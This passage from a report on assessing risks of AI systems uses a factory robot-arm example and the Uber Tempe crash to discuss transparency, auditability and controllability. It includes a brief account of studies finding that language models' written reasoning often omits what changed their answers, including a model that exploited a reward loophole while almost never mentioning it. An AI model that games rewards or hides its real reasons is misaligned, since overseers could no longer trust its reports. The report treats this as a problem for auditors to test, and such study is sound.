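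Such evidence is weaker than it sounds. If a detector has run for 10,000 hours without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one accident in 3,300 hours, which still allows more than two accidents a year in a cell that runs 8,000 hours a year. Even that bound applies only if the 10,000 hours came from halls with similar people, light and work. Both documents also warn that people become less alert to the risks of a technology they are used to, so long experience can even do some harm.

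### The Fraunhofer procedure

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, turn properties into an assessment procedure. Their work, the AI Assessment Catalog of Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS research institute, has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each has between two and five risk areas, 19 in all. After a short description of the system, the assessment goes as follows:

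1. **Protection requirements.** For each dimension, the assessor rates the damage that a failure could do as low, medium or high. If it is low, she skips the dimension. Reliability can never be low, because if wrong answers did no damage, a random generator could replace the system.
2. **Risk analysis and objectives.** In each risk area of the remaining dimensions, she identifies the relevant risks and states what residual risk is acceptable.
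3. **Criteria.** She chooses measurable criteria where possible. The catalogue doesn't prescribe thresholds, because a limit that suits one system would be too loose or too strict for another.
4. **Measures.** The developer documents measures in the data, the AI component, the software and devices around it, and its operation.
5. **Overall assessment.** The assessor judges whether the measures meet the criteria in each risk area, and records any shortfall. She then sums up each dimension and finally weighs the dimensions against each other.

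The risk areas help with the problem of robustness "under any circumstances". Under reliability, the catalogue separates ordinary inputs, disturbed inputs that the system should still process correctly, and inputs outside its domain, which it should detect and intercept. The factory therefore has to decide whether the detector should work in steam. If so, the assessor tests whether it finds people there. If not, she tests whether it recognises the steam and the arm stops.

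A weakness is that the assessor rates the properties in the first step, before the risk analysis, so she needs to know roughly what could go wrong before she has looked. If she believes that the camera stores nothing, she may rate data protection as low, skip it, and never discover that the log of near misses contains pictures of the staff.

Poretschkin and colleagues also deliberately limit the catalogue to risks that are specific to AI, and usually assume a single AI component. They exclude code quality and hardware security, as well as safety risks that exist even when the AI application works without error. The hand crushed after the factory speeds up the arm is arguably one of these, since the detector does exactly what its designers intended. These exclusions are reasonable for a supplement to other standards, as long as somebody also uses those standards. Poretschkin and colleagues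 add that their list of risks is not exhaustive and that the assessor still has to look for others.

### Why the mapping is simpler in computer security

In computer security, a property can lead almost directly to a threat. STRIDE is a scheme from Microsoft whose name consists of the initials of six threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each with the property that guards against it:

| Threat | Property |
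|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | Authentication |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | Integrity |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have) | Authorization |

The analyst divides a system into components and checks each against the six STRIDE threats. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling again STRIDE* (2007), each category has its own countermeasures, so classifying a threat narrows down the remedies. The structure also seems to help people find threats. Microsoft used to ask people to brainstorm from a diagram of the system, and found that a chart of properties and threats worked much better.

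The pairs work because each threat is, more or less by definition, a violation of its property. If someone tampers with a file, the file has lost its integrity. Even so, the pairing is partly a convention. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a teaching table, assigns spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege all to "integrity of origin". The pairs also leave out the harm that will follow, since this depends on which file the attacker changed.

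An accident in the robot cell doesn't correspond to a single property. The detector may miss a worker because of her clothes, the light, a new camera or a patch on her jacket, and these factors fall under different properties. One factor can also weaken several properties. If a technician replaces the camera without telling anyone, the detector may become less robust, the supplier lacks information it needs, and an investigator may be unable to tell which camera took which picture. The mapping between risk factors and properties is therefore many-to-many.

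Losing one property can also cause the loss of another. Senior and Taylor (2025), in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, extend Spyderisk, a risk assessment tool from the University of Southampton, to model these chains. In their example, the training data lose integrity, which makes the training algorithm unreliable. The model's parameters then lose integrity, the model becomes unreliable, and its predictions become inaccurate. Validating the model can break the chain if it reveals that the parameters are wrong. Each property belongs to a particular part of the system, so "integrity" means something different for the data than for the parameters. The tool builds such chains automatically from a description of the system and raises the estimated likelihood of each later threat accordingly. Senior and Taylor have so far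 encoded a first set of threats to accuracy and fairness. They represent the connections between properties but don't measure how often they occur, because they don't compare the chains with real accidents.

### The robot cell as a matrix

Suppose the supplier of the robot cell trained its detector on photographs of people in everyday clothes. Steimers and Schneider warn that a system that identifies people in social media photos may not recognise workers in protective equipment, because its training data included no such workers. The robot cell's detector may likewise miss a welder wearing a hood and padded suit.

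As with the kneeling workers, the overall score can hide this. In an invented example, 95% of the people who enter the cell wear ordinary clothes, and the detector finds 99.9% of them. The other 5% wear welding gear, and it finds only 90% of them. The detector then finds 99.4% of people overall, which doesn't look alarming, but the welders account for 84% of the misses.

The matrix lists this risk with the others. Each row shows a weak property, the factor it leads to, the resulting hazard and a possible measure.

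| Weak property | Risk factor | Hazard | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | No training images of welding gear | Arm keeps moving beside a welder | Add images of the gear used in this hall, and test each outfit separately |
| Robustness, transparency | A technician fits a different camera and doesn't tell the supplier | Arm keeps moving beside people in dark corners | Lock the arm after a camera change until the detector passes a test in the hall |
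| Functional correctness | Faster arm, same two-metre limit | Arm stops too late | Tie the limit to the arm's speed |
| Security | Patches that fool the detector | Arm keeps moving beside the wearer | Add a sensor that doesn't rely on images |
| Reliability, time behaviour | Overloaded processor or slow network | Stop command arrives late | Stop the arm when no new result arrives in time |
| Controllability | Supervisor can switch off the camera while the arm runs | Arm moves with no protection | Make the arm stop when the camera is off |
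| Auditability | No record of near misses | The same people go undetected for months | Log near misses and review them regularly |

The analyst should read down the hazard column before choosing measures. The welding gear, the new camera and the patches all lead to the same hazard, an arm that moves beside someone the detector has missed. New training images would help only with the gear, whereas a sensor that doesn't rely on images could protect people in all three cases. The sensor wouldn't help with the faster arm if the stopping distance remained too short. The analyst should also check whether a measure in one row affects another. For example, retraining the detector on welding gear makes the test of the new camera out of date.

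No organisation can fill in the matrix alone. The supplier knows what was in the training images but may not know that welders cross the hall. The factory knows about the welders and the faster arm, but perhaps only the maintenance firm knows that the camera is a different model.

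## What risks come with poor transparency, explainability and auditability?

The supplier, the factory and the maintenance firm each know something the others need, so an accident can happen that they could have foreseen by pooling what they knew. Transparency, explainability and auditability describe whether such knowledge reaches people who can use it and whether anyone can check it. The catalogues often merge these properties or leave one out, even though a system can do well on one and badly on the others.

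### Telling the three apart

**Transparency** concerns whether information about a system reaches the people who need it. **Explainability** is how well a system can express the factors behind a result in a way people understand. **Auditability** is how well an independent party can check claims about the system using records, access to the system and tests.

Suppose the supplier publishes its person detector, with all the code and training images. When the detector misses a kneeling packer, still nobody can say why, because the model consists of millions of numbers and none of them stands for "kneeling". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a system may be opaque: deliberate concealment, a reader's lack of technical skill, and the model's size or complexity. Publishing the model removes only the concealment. Experts may still be unable to explain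 how the training data led to these numbers, partly because the order of the data also affects the result. They may also be unable to explain the model's output for a given picture.

Real publications usually contain less than this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the training-data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Someone who downloaded a detector released without that recipe couldn't find out whether its training images included kneeling people.

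Conversely, a secret model's results can be explained. The RISE method covers random parts of a picture many times, records how the model's output changes, and produces a heat map of the parts that matter most to the output. It needs only inputs and outputs, so the supplier can keep the model secret. ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats an earlier ISO/IEC report's observation that developers can often reach a desirable level of explainability without a high level of transparency. Steimers and Schneider likewise think it is not quite correct to call transparency a prerequisite for explainability, though they say it helps.

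What counts as "desirable" depends on who needs the explanation. A packer who wonders why the robot arm stopped may be satisfied with a heat map showing that the detector mistook a hanging coat for a person. A certifier wants to know whether the detector will recognise a welder next winter, and a heat map of one picture can't show that.

In the third case, the supplier provides a thick manual, publishes its test results and explains every stop, but keeps the logs on its own servers and forbids outside tests in its contract. The factory then has no way to check whether the information is true. A supplier could also do the reverse, keeping an unexplained detector secret from the public but letting an independent inspector test it and read the logs in confidence. The workers would probably be better off with the detector the inspector can test.

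### From missing information to injury

Poor information rarely injures anyone by itself. Injuries usually involve another fault, such as a detector that misses people in dark corners, and the quality of the information affects who finds that fault and how soon, if anyone does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new camera leads to one near miss a month and one injury every two years. If the factory logs near misses and investigates after the third, it finds the fault after about three months and should expect about 0.13 injuries in that time. Without a log, it learns of the fault from the first injury, so the expected number is one, about eight times as many. A test of the detector would give the same result with or without the log.

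It also matters who can see the evidence. The packer sees the arm moving beside her but may think this is normal, and the supplier, who could retrain the detector, isn't in the hall. If only the supplier can read the logs, the only organisation able to notice the pattern would also have to pay for a recall.

Missing information also makes the risk estimate less certain. Suppose the supplier has tested the detector on 3,000 images of kneeling people without a miss, enough to support an upper limit of one in a thousand on the miss rate. If it doesn't share the results and the factory can test only 300 images of its own, a test without misses supports a limit of only one in a hundred. A cautious analyst then has to assume a miss rate ten times higher for the same detector.

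Information also affects whether a worker can avoid the harm, because she has to know the arm won't stop. In the earlier example with ten injuries a year, half of the people the detector missed failed to get out of the way. Suppose the factory adds a lamp that lights up whenever the detector has found someone, so a packer who sees no light knows to step back. If the lamp cut the share who fail to get away to a tenth, injuries would fall to two a year.

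The analyst should use opacity to widen the range of the estimate for the missed worker and to lengthen the estimated time until somebody notices the fault. Giving opacity its own risk score could count the same injury twice.

In exceptional cases, poor information leads to harm fairly directly. In an example from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an automated car drives carefully because of black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, can't understand why the car is so cautious, and takes over. Too much transparency can also do harm by confusing people. A screen with forty confidence values wouldn't help a packer decide whether to reach in for a jammed box.

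### Who needs to know what

Steimers and Schneider assess these risks for two groups of people. The first is users and other affected people, who may have nobody able to explain the system's decisions to them adequately. The second is experts such as developers, testers and certifiers, who may not understand the system's behaviour well enough to do their work. The table shows the information Steimers and Schneider consider most relevant to each reader, with examples from the robot cell.

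| Reader | Most relevant information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The type of application, its degree of automation, and the basis of its results; also its objectives and known constraints | The arm stops for people within two metres, but the detector may miss them in steam |
| Developers | Design decisions, assumptions, algorithms, training methods and quality assurance | The team adapted a public model, using pictures of standing adults |
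| Auditors and certifiers | All of the above, and where, when, why and how the developer collected and protected the data | The supplier took the pictures in one bright hall in summer |

This seems too little for the developers, who also need information from the factory, such as what the welders wear. A supplier that knows nothing about the factory can't choose the right training images, yet discussions of transparency mostly concern what suppliers should tell others.

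Other fields have similar lists. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, calls for clear information about a system's purpose, the conditions under which it should work as intended, and its expected accuracy. Patients should also know when a hospital uses AI. The information must suit its reader. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* warns that current explanations may be too technical for politicians, professionals and scientists as well as laypeople. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes first responders and bystanders among the possible recipients of explanations. A paramedic freeing someone from under a robot arm urgently needs to know how to keep it from restarting, and a heat map would not help her.

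To describe how much a system offers, Steimers and Schneider use four degrees, from best to worst:

1. **Explainable:** the system provides clear and coherent explanations.
2. **Articulable:** it can extract the most relevant features and roughly represent how they interact.
3. **Comprehensible:** it can't explain its behaviour in real time, but people can at least verify the explanations against facts.
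4. **Black box:** no information is available about how it works.

The scale combines transparency and explainability, so it has no good place for a model that nobody can explain despite plenty of published information about it. More seriously, the top degree requires explanations to be clear and coherent, but only the third degree mentions checking them against facts. A system that gave fluent but false reasons could therefore count as "explainable". For a safety analysis, being able to verify an explanation matters more than getting it immediately.

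### Clear explanations that are wrong

Steimers and Schneider, like ISO/IEC TR 5469, warn that a system can give clear and coherent information about its decisions that is inaccurate or incomplete. The ISO/IEC report gives the example of an explanation extracted from the middle layers of a neural network, which can't justify safe behaviour by itself because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate it. A heat map can mislead for a similar reason. If it highlights the worker's head in every picture, an engineer may conclude that the detector looks for heads, although it might rely just as much on the bright floor around her.

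Language models make the problem more pressing because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and it reads like an explanation. Researchers call this reasoning **faithful** if it reflects what led to the answer. If the factory asked a language model to review its near misses and recommend whether to change the two-metre limit, the manager would want to know whether the model's stated reasons had led to its recommendation.

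*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in six settings where a loophole earned a high score without solving the task. The model learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of the tasks, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the loophole less than 2% of the time.

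*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planting hints. It used pairs of questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then the same question with the films swapped. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers through honest reasoning. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

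The same Claude model did badly in one study and almost perfectly in the other, but the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which they knew that a hint had changed the answer, so their percentages don't measure how often ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. The paired questions reveal only errors that produce a contradiction, so a model that gave a consistent answer for an unstated reason would pass. The models are also old now, and the percentages may be quite different for newer ones. Still, both studies suggest that a stated reason is a hypothesis about the model, which people can test. The factory could remove the paragraph about production targets from the near-miss reports and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, and the stated reasons never mentioned production, the manager shouldn't rely on those reasons.

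### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs records of what happened, documents that describe what should have happened, and enough access to compare the two.

An investigator can't reproduce a detector's miss unless the system logged the picture it received. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that explanation methods can help after an incident if the input was recorded, and recommends using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety. For the robot cell, a useful log would contain the picture, the model version, the detector's output, the arm's speed, the stop command and whether the camera was on. Storing pictures of staff raises privacy questions, but some laws require logs.

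But if the detector writes the log itself and doesn't detect the kneeling packer, it can't record the near miss. The factory needs a second source, such as a light barrier or reports from the workers, and the auditor should compare the two. Otherwise an empty log could mean either that there were no near misses or that the detector missed them.

**Documentation** gives the auditor claims to check, such as the stated operating conditions, the test results and the reasons for the two-metre limit. **Access** can take several forms:

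- With **black-box access**, she can give the system inputs and observe its outputs. This is enough to discover that the detector misses kneeling people, if she thinks of testing them.
- With **white-box access**, she can also inspect the model's parameters and internal states. She could use optimisation to search for a patch that hides its wearer, and wouldn't have to guess at one.
- With **organisational access**, she can interview staff and read contracts, incident reports and internal test results. This is how she would learn about the production bonus that tempts supervisors to switch the camera off.

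More technical access doesn't replace organisational access, because no analysis of the model's parameters would reveal the bonus.

Four entries of ISO/IEC 25059, one of them in the draft's service model, cover parts of auditability:

| Entry | What it offers an auditor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A record of which account switched the camera off | Whether she may see the record |
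| Testability | A practical way to set test criteria and run the tests | Whether anyone but the supplier may run them |
| Analysability | Help in diagnosing why the detector failed | Whether the diagnosis is independent |
| Traceability (services) | A link between the service's outcomes and users' needs | Which data and model version led to a decision |

A supplier could do well on all four and still refuse an inspection. An assessor who uses ISO/IEC 25059 should therefore also ask who has the right to inspect, and what happens if the supplier refuses.

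### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the large models that companies build into other products, there is a public measure of disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe its third edition. The researchers behind it, who come from Stanford and other universities, score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators:

- 34 **upstream** indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power.
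- 30 **model** indicators cover its properties, capabilities, risks and release.
- 36 **downstream** indicators cover its use, monitoring and effects.

In 2025, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven wrote their own reports. For the other six, the team collected public information, partly with the help of AI agents, whose findings people then checked. Companies could respond and clarify their practices. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, and the companies fell into three groups:

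| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their measures against those risks. Wan and colleagues found that companies overall disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Releasing open models doesn't guarantee a high score, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all did so and averaged 30. Companies that mainly serve other businesses scored much higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

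The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index rather than growing secrecy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, changed its indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would be about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall.

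Some of the decline seems real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The stricter indicators may explain part of these losses, but IBM and Writer raised their scores under the same indicators.

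The Index measures whether companies disclose information, which limits what a risk analyst can infer from a score. A company can earn the point for publishing a risk evaluation even if the evaluation shows that the model is dangerous. Each indicator has the same weight, so disclosing how much water training used counts as much as disclosing who evaluated the model's risks. The team behind the Index can't verify from outside whether every statement is true. The Index also barely covers explainability. One indicator covers whether users can see the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer, but not whether that text accurately reflects how the model reached the answer.

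A few indicators cover auditability, such as whether outsiders evaluated the model before release and whether the company promises not to sue researchers who test it in good faith. They don't show whether those outsiders had enough access to find problems. Each score also applies to the company's flagship model at the time, and a factory may well be using a different one. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists flagships including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

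The individual indicators are probably more useful to the factory than the scores, because the factory can turn them into questions for its language model supplier. It could ask which risks the developer tested for, who else tested the model, and how customers learn about changes to it. It should also ask whether the training data included the test questions. No company in the Index adequately disclosed this, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high test score comes from questions the model had already seen.

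## What risks come with poor controllability?

**Controllability** is the degree to which a person or another outside agent can intervene in a system's functioning in time. When it is weak, a fault can injure someone even after people have noticed it. For example, a packer may realise that a robot arm's detector has missed her but be unable to stop the arm before it hits her.

### User controllability and intervenability

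The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), distinguishes user controllability, which covers a user's interventions for any purpose, from intervenability, which covers an operator's interventions to prevent a harm or a hazard. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if the robot cell's pause button lets the arm finish placing its box before it stops, the button suits a packer who wants to straighten a crooked pallet but is useless to a supervisor who sees the arm swinging towards a colleague.

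The committee doesn't explain why it put intervenability under security. In ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), the draft of the first edition, intervenability mainly requires that someone can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one, which sounds more like safety. The draft defines the term with those for quality in use but describes it in the product model, so the committee may not have been sure where it belonged.

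One possible reason is that security also covers who may do what to a system. A saboteur could misuse the ability to intervene in the robot cell. But an engineer who thinks of intervention mainly as something to restrict might put the stop button behind a password. It is better to let anyone stop the arm but only authorised people restart it, which is the usual compromise.

Neither entry covers people who are not users or operators, such as the worker outside the cell who sees an accident coming but has no stop button.

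### Control points and taking over

The most detailed guidance is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200. ISO/IEC call whoever intervenes the controller, who may be a person or another technical system, and define several terms:

- A **control point** is a part of the system's interface where the controller can act, such as a switch, a software function or a receiver for signals. The robot cell's control points might include the stop button, the speed setting and the gripper release.
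- The **span of control** is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a pallet, the stop button alone leaves the hand trapped. The rescuer also needs a control that moves the arm back.
- **Engagement** means taking over a set of control points, and **disengagement** means releasing them. Together they make up a transfer of control.
- The **cost of control** includes the time, energy and material that an intervention uses, and its effects on the surroundings, such as a box that falls when the arm stops abruptly.

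A transfer only hands over the control points, so a supervisor who has switched the arm to manual mode must still act before it will avoid anybody. Transfers can also confuse people. If a technician takes over the arm from a panel inside the cell and the supervisor at the console doesn't know, he may restart it while she is working beside it.

According to ISO/IEC, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to the controller and can accept and execute the controller's instructions. Either ability can fail without the other. If the supervisor's screen has frozen on an old picture, the stop button still works, but he sees no reason to press it. If the button sends its signal through the computer that runs the detector, an overload can leave him able to see the arm moving but unable to stop it. ISO/IEC call this an out-of-control state.

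They also distinguish between whether a system is safe and whether it works as specified. In their example, a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed but hasn't entered an unsafe state. A system can also meet its specification and still be unsafe. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so if nobody can tell whether there is a person in the cell, the assessor should assume that there is.

The robot cell needs another way to stop the arm when a stop command fails, such as a switch that cuts the motor's power. ISO/IEC TS 8200 suggests that a system that fails to reach the intended state can return to its original state, or stay there and try again. That advice doesn't work here, because the original state is a moving arm.

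### Levels of automation

How much a person can correct an AI system depends on how much of the work it does alone. ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains a scale for this, based on ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI.

| Level | Division of work | In the robot cell | What a person can still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | A worker steers the arm with a joystick | Every movement, before it happens |
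| Assistance | The system assists the operator | A screen marks people near the arm | Every movement, but she may stop looking for people the screen doesn't mark |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run automatically under an outside agent's control | The gripper closes by itself | Everything except the grip |
| Conditional automation | The system performs a specific task continuously, and an outside agent is ready to take over | The arm stacks boxes while a supervisor watches | Whatever he notices and can stop in time |
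| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention | The arm works alone until a pallet is full | Mostly the work between pallets |
| Full automation | The system performs its whole mission without outside intervention | The arm works through the night in an empty hall | The instructions beforehand and the results afterwards |
| Autonomy | The system can change its operating domain or goals without outside intervention, control or oversight | The arm starts unloading lorries outside the cell | Possibly nothing, since even the instructions may no longer apply |

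The biggest change comes at conditional automation, where the person switches from doing the work to watching it. If she looks away, the robot arm keeps working, whereas at lower levels it would have no instructions to follow.

A system that normally works "without outside intervention" can still allow people to interrupt it. A fully automated robot arm, for example, can have a stop button. ISO/IEC TS 8200 says that controllability matters at every level of automation. However, a stop button helps only if someone is there to press it, and fewer people are present at higher levels of automation.

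### The race against harm

An intervention prevents an injury only if someone notices the danger, decides what to do and acts, and the system responds, all before the harm occurs. In the earlier example, a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and reaches it 1.25 seconds after crossing the two-metre limit. Suppose the detector needs 0.2 seconds to find her, the arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop, and a supervisor is watching with his hand near the stop button.

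| Step | Detector works | Detector misses her |
|---|---|---|
| Detector should respond | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Supervisor notices that the arm hasn't slowed down | | 1.0 s |
| He decides that this is a fault | | 0.5 s |
| He presses the button | | 0.5 s |
| Arm stops | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| **Total** | **1.0 s** | **3.0 s** |

The detector has a quarter of a second to spare, while the supervisor is 1.75 seconds too late. Even if the arm stopped instantly, he couldn't save her, because he needs 2.2 seconds just to press the button. He is slow partly because he can't recognise the fault before the detector should have responded. He could press the button whenever anyone approached, but then the factory wouldn't need the detector.

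The factory could give him enough time by extending the limit to 4.8 metres, the distance she walks in three seconds. But the larger zone would cover almost six times as much floor, so the arm would stop far more often for people who were in no danger. Needless stops like these tempted the supervisor to switch off the camera.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Using the car's data, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

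Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classifies Herzberg as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
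| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
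| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object each time and couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane.

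Uber had also limited how the car could respond. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software held off braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when this second began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software slowed the car gradually instead of using the full permitted braking to reduce the injury.

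The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how long an operator had to react. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, so it needed about 22 metres to stop. An operator watching the road would have had the other 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to react. The last chance to stop by braking fully came a little over one second before the impact. The software detected the emergency at about that moment, but then left a one-second delay for the operator to act, without having given any warning.

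The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle tests.

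Under TS 8200, the car met the second condition for controllability, because the operator could have taken over at any time by braking, steering or pressing a knob. It fell short on the first, because she had no sign that the software had misjudged the object ahead. Even an attentive operator who saw Herzberg would have had to guess whether the car was about to brake. When the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, she disengaged the whole system, including any slowdown it had begun, and she wasn't yet braking herself. This was too late to make a difference, but a takeover can remove the system's protection before the person has replaced it.

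### When supervisors don't help

NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of **automation complacency**, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, while competitors such as Cruise used two. Uber had installed a tablet that made monitoring simpler, but NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the one who remained. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

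A single crash can't show how often supervisors succeed, especially since a successful takeover rarely leads to an accident report. But the arithmetic of supervision suggests that the problem is general. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot cell's detector misses one person in a thousand:

- If the supervisor catches nine out of ten misses, the arm endangers one person in 10,000.
- If he has grown bored and catches only one in ten, it endangers about one in 1,100, so he adds almost nothing.
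- If the factory relies on him and buys a cheaper detector that misses one in 500, it endangers about one in 560. The cell is now more dangerous than the original detector would have been with nobody watching.

An assessor who simply notes that a human supervises the arm can't distinguish these cases.

People can also defer to a system when they have plenty of time. Suppose a bank officer reviews the loans that a credit system recommends refusing, and agrees with 99 out of 100 recommendations. The system may be very good, or the officer may have stopped reading the applications. The bank can find out by adding applications that it knows the system wrongly recommended refusing. If the officer agrees with those recommendations too, his review provides no protection, even though the bank can truthfully say that a person makes every decision.

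People can also intervene when the system is right, as when a driver takes over from a car that is driving cautiously on black ice. By most measures the car's controllability is excellent, since the driver takes over in time and the car responds. The definition of user controllability covers this mistake only through the word "appropriately", which the definition of intervenability doesn't contain. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce a risk enough and can introduce new ones. A test of controllability should therefore count harmful interventions as well as missed ones.

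### Technical supervisors and better interfaces

One response is to have another machine handle the part of the supervision that needs the fastest reactions. In the robot cell, a light barrier or laser scanner could stop the arm whenever anything came too close, whether or not the camera had recognised it as a person. Such a device has the same 1.25 seconds as the human supervisor, but it isn't affected by boredom and needs far less time to react.

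The car in Tempe had a device of this kind, but Uber had switched it off. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted systems that warn of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled them during tests because their radar might interfere with its own. NTSB report three pieces of evidence that they could have helped:

- Volvo's simulations suggested that the standard car might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
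- Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.
- In European tests, another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 60 km/h. Uber's car was travelling at about 72 km/h.

The simulations came from the manufacturer, and the tests don't show how the equipment would have worked alongside Uber's radar. Still, together they are fairly strong evidence that a simple independent device would have done more than the operator did.

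After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it couldn't avoid a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so its claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

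Technical supervisors have limits too. A light barrier can easily check whether something is near the arm, but no simple device can check whether a refused loan was justified. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for very complex decisions, or for systems that have learned new behaviour. For complex decisions, ISO/IEC suggest helping the human supervisor with a simulation of what would happen under each option. Using the simulation takes time, so it suits the loan officer better than someone standing beside a moving arm.

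Interfaces can also shorten the time a person needs to notice a fault. A display of the car's planned path would have shown an attentive operator that it wasn't going to brake for Herzberg. But an alarm for every unknown object would probably sound so often that operators would ignore it. Uber had held back the braking for a similar reason, fearing that false alarms would lead to violent manoeuvres.

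The most reliable improvement may be to remove the time limit. Steimers and Schneider suggest in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that a system could ask a person to check an uncertain prediction, but that a robot arm would have to go into a safe state first. If the arm stops before it asks, the supervisor can take a minute to look behind the pallet. This works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty and a safe state is available. A car on a motorway, for example, can't safely stop in its lane.

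### Systems that keep learning

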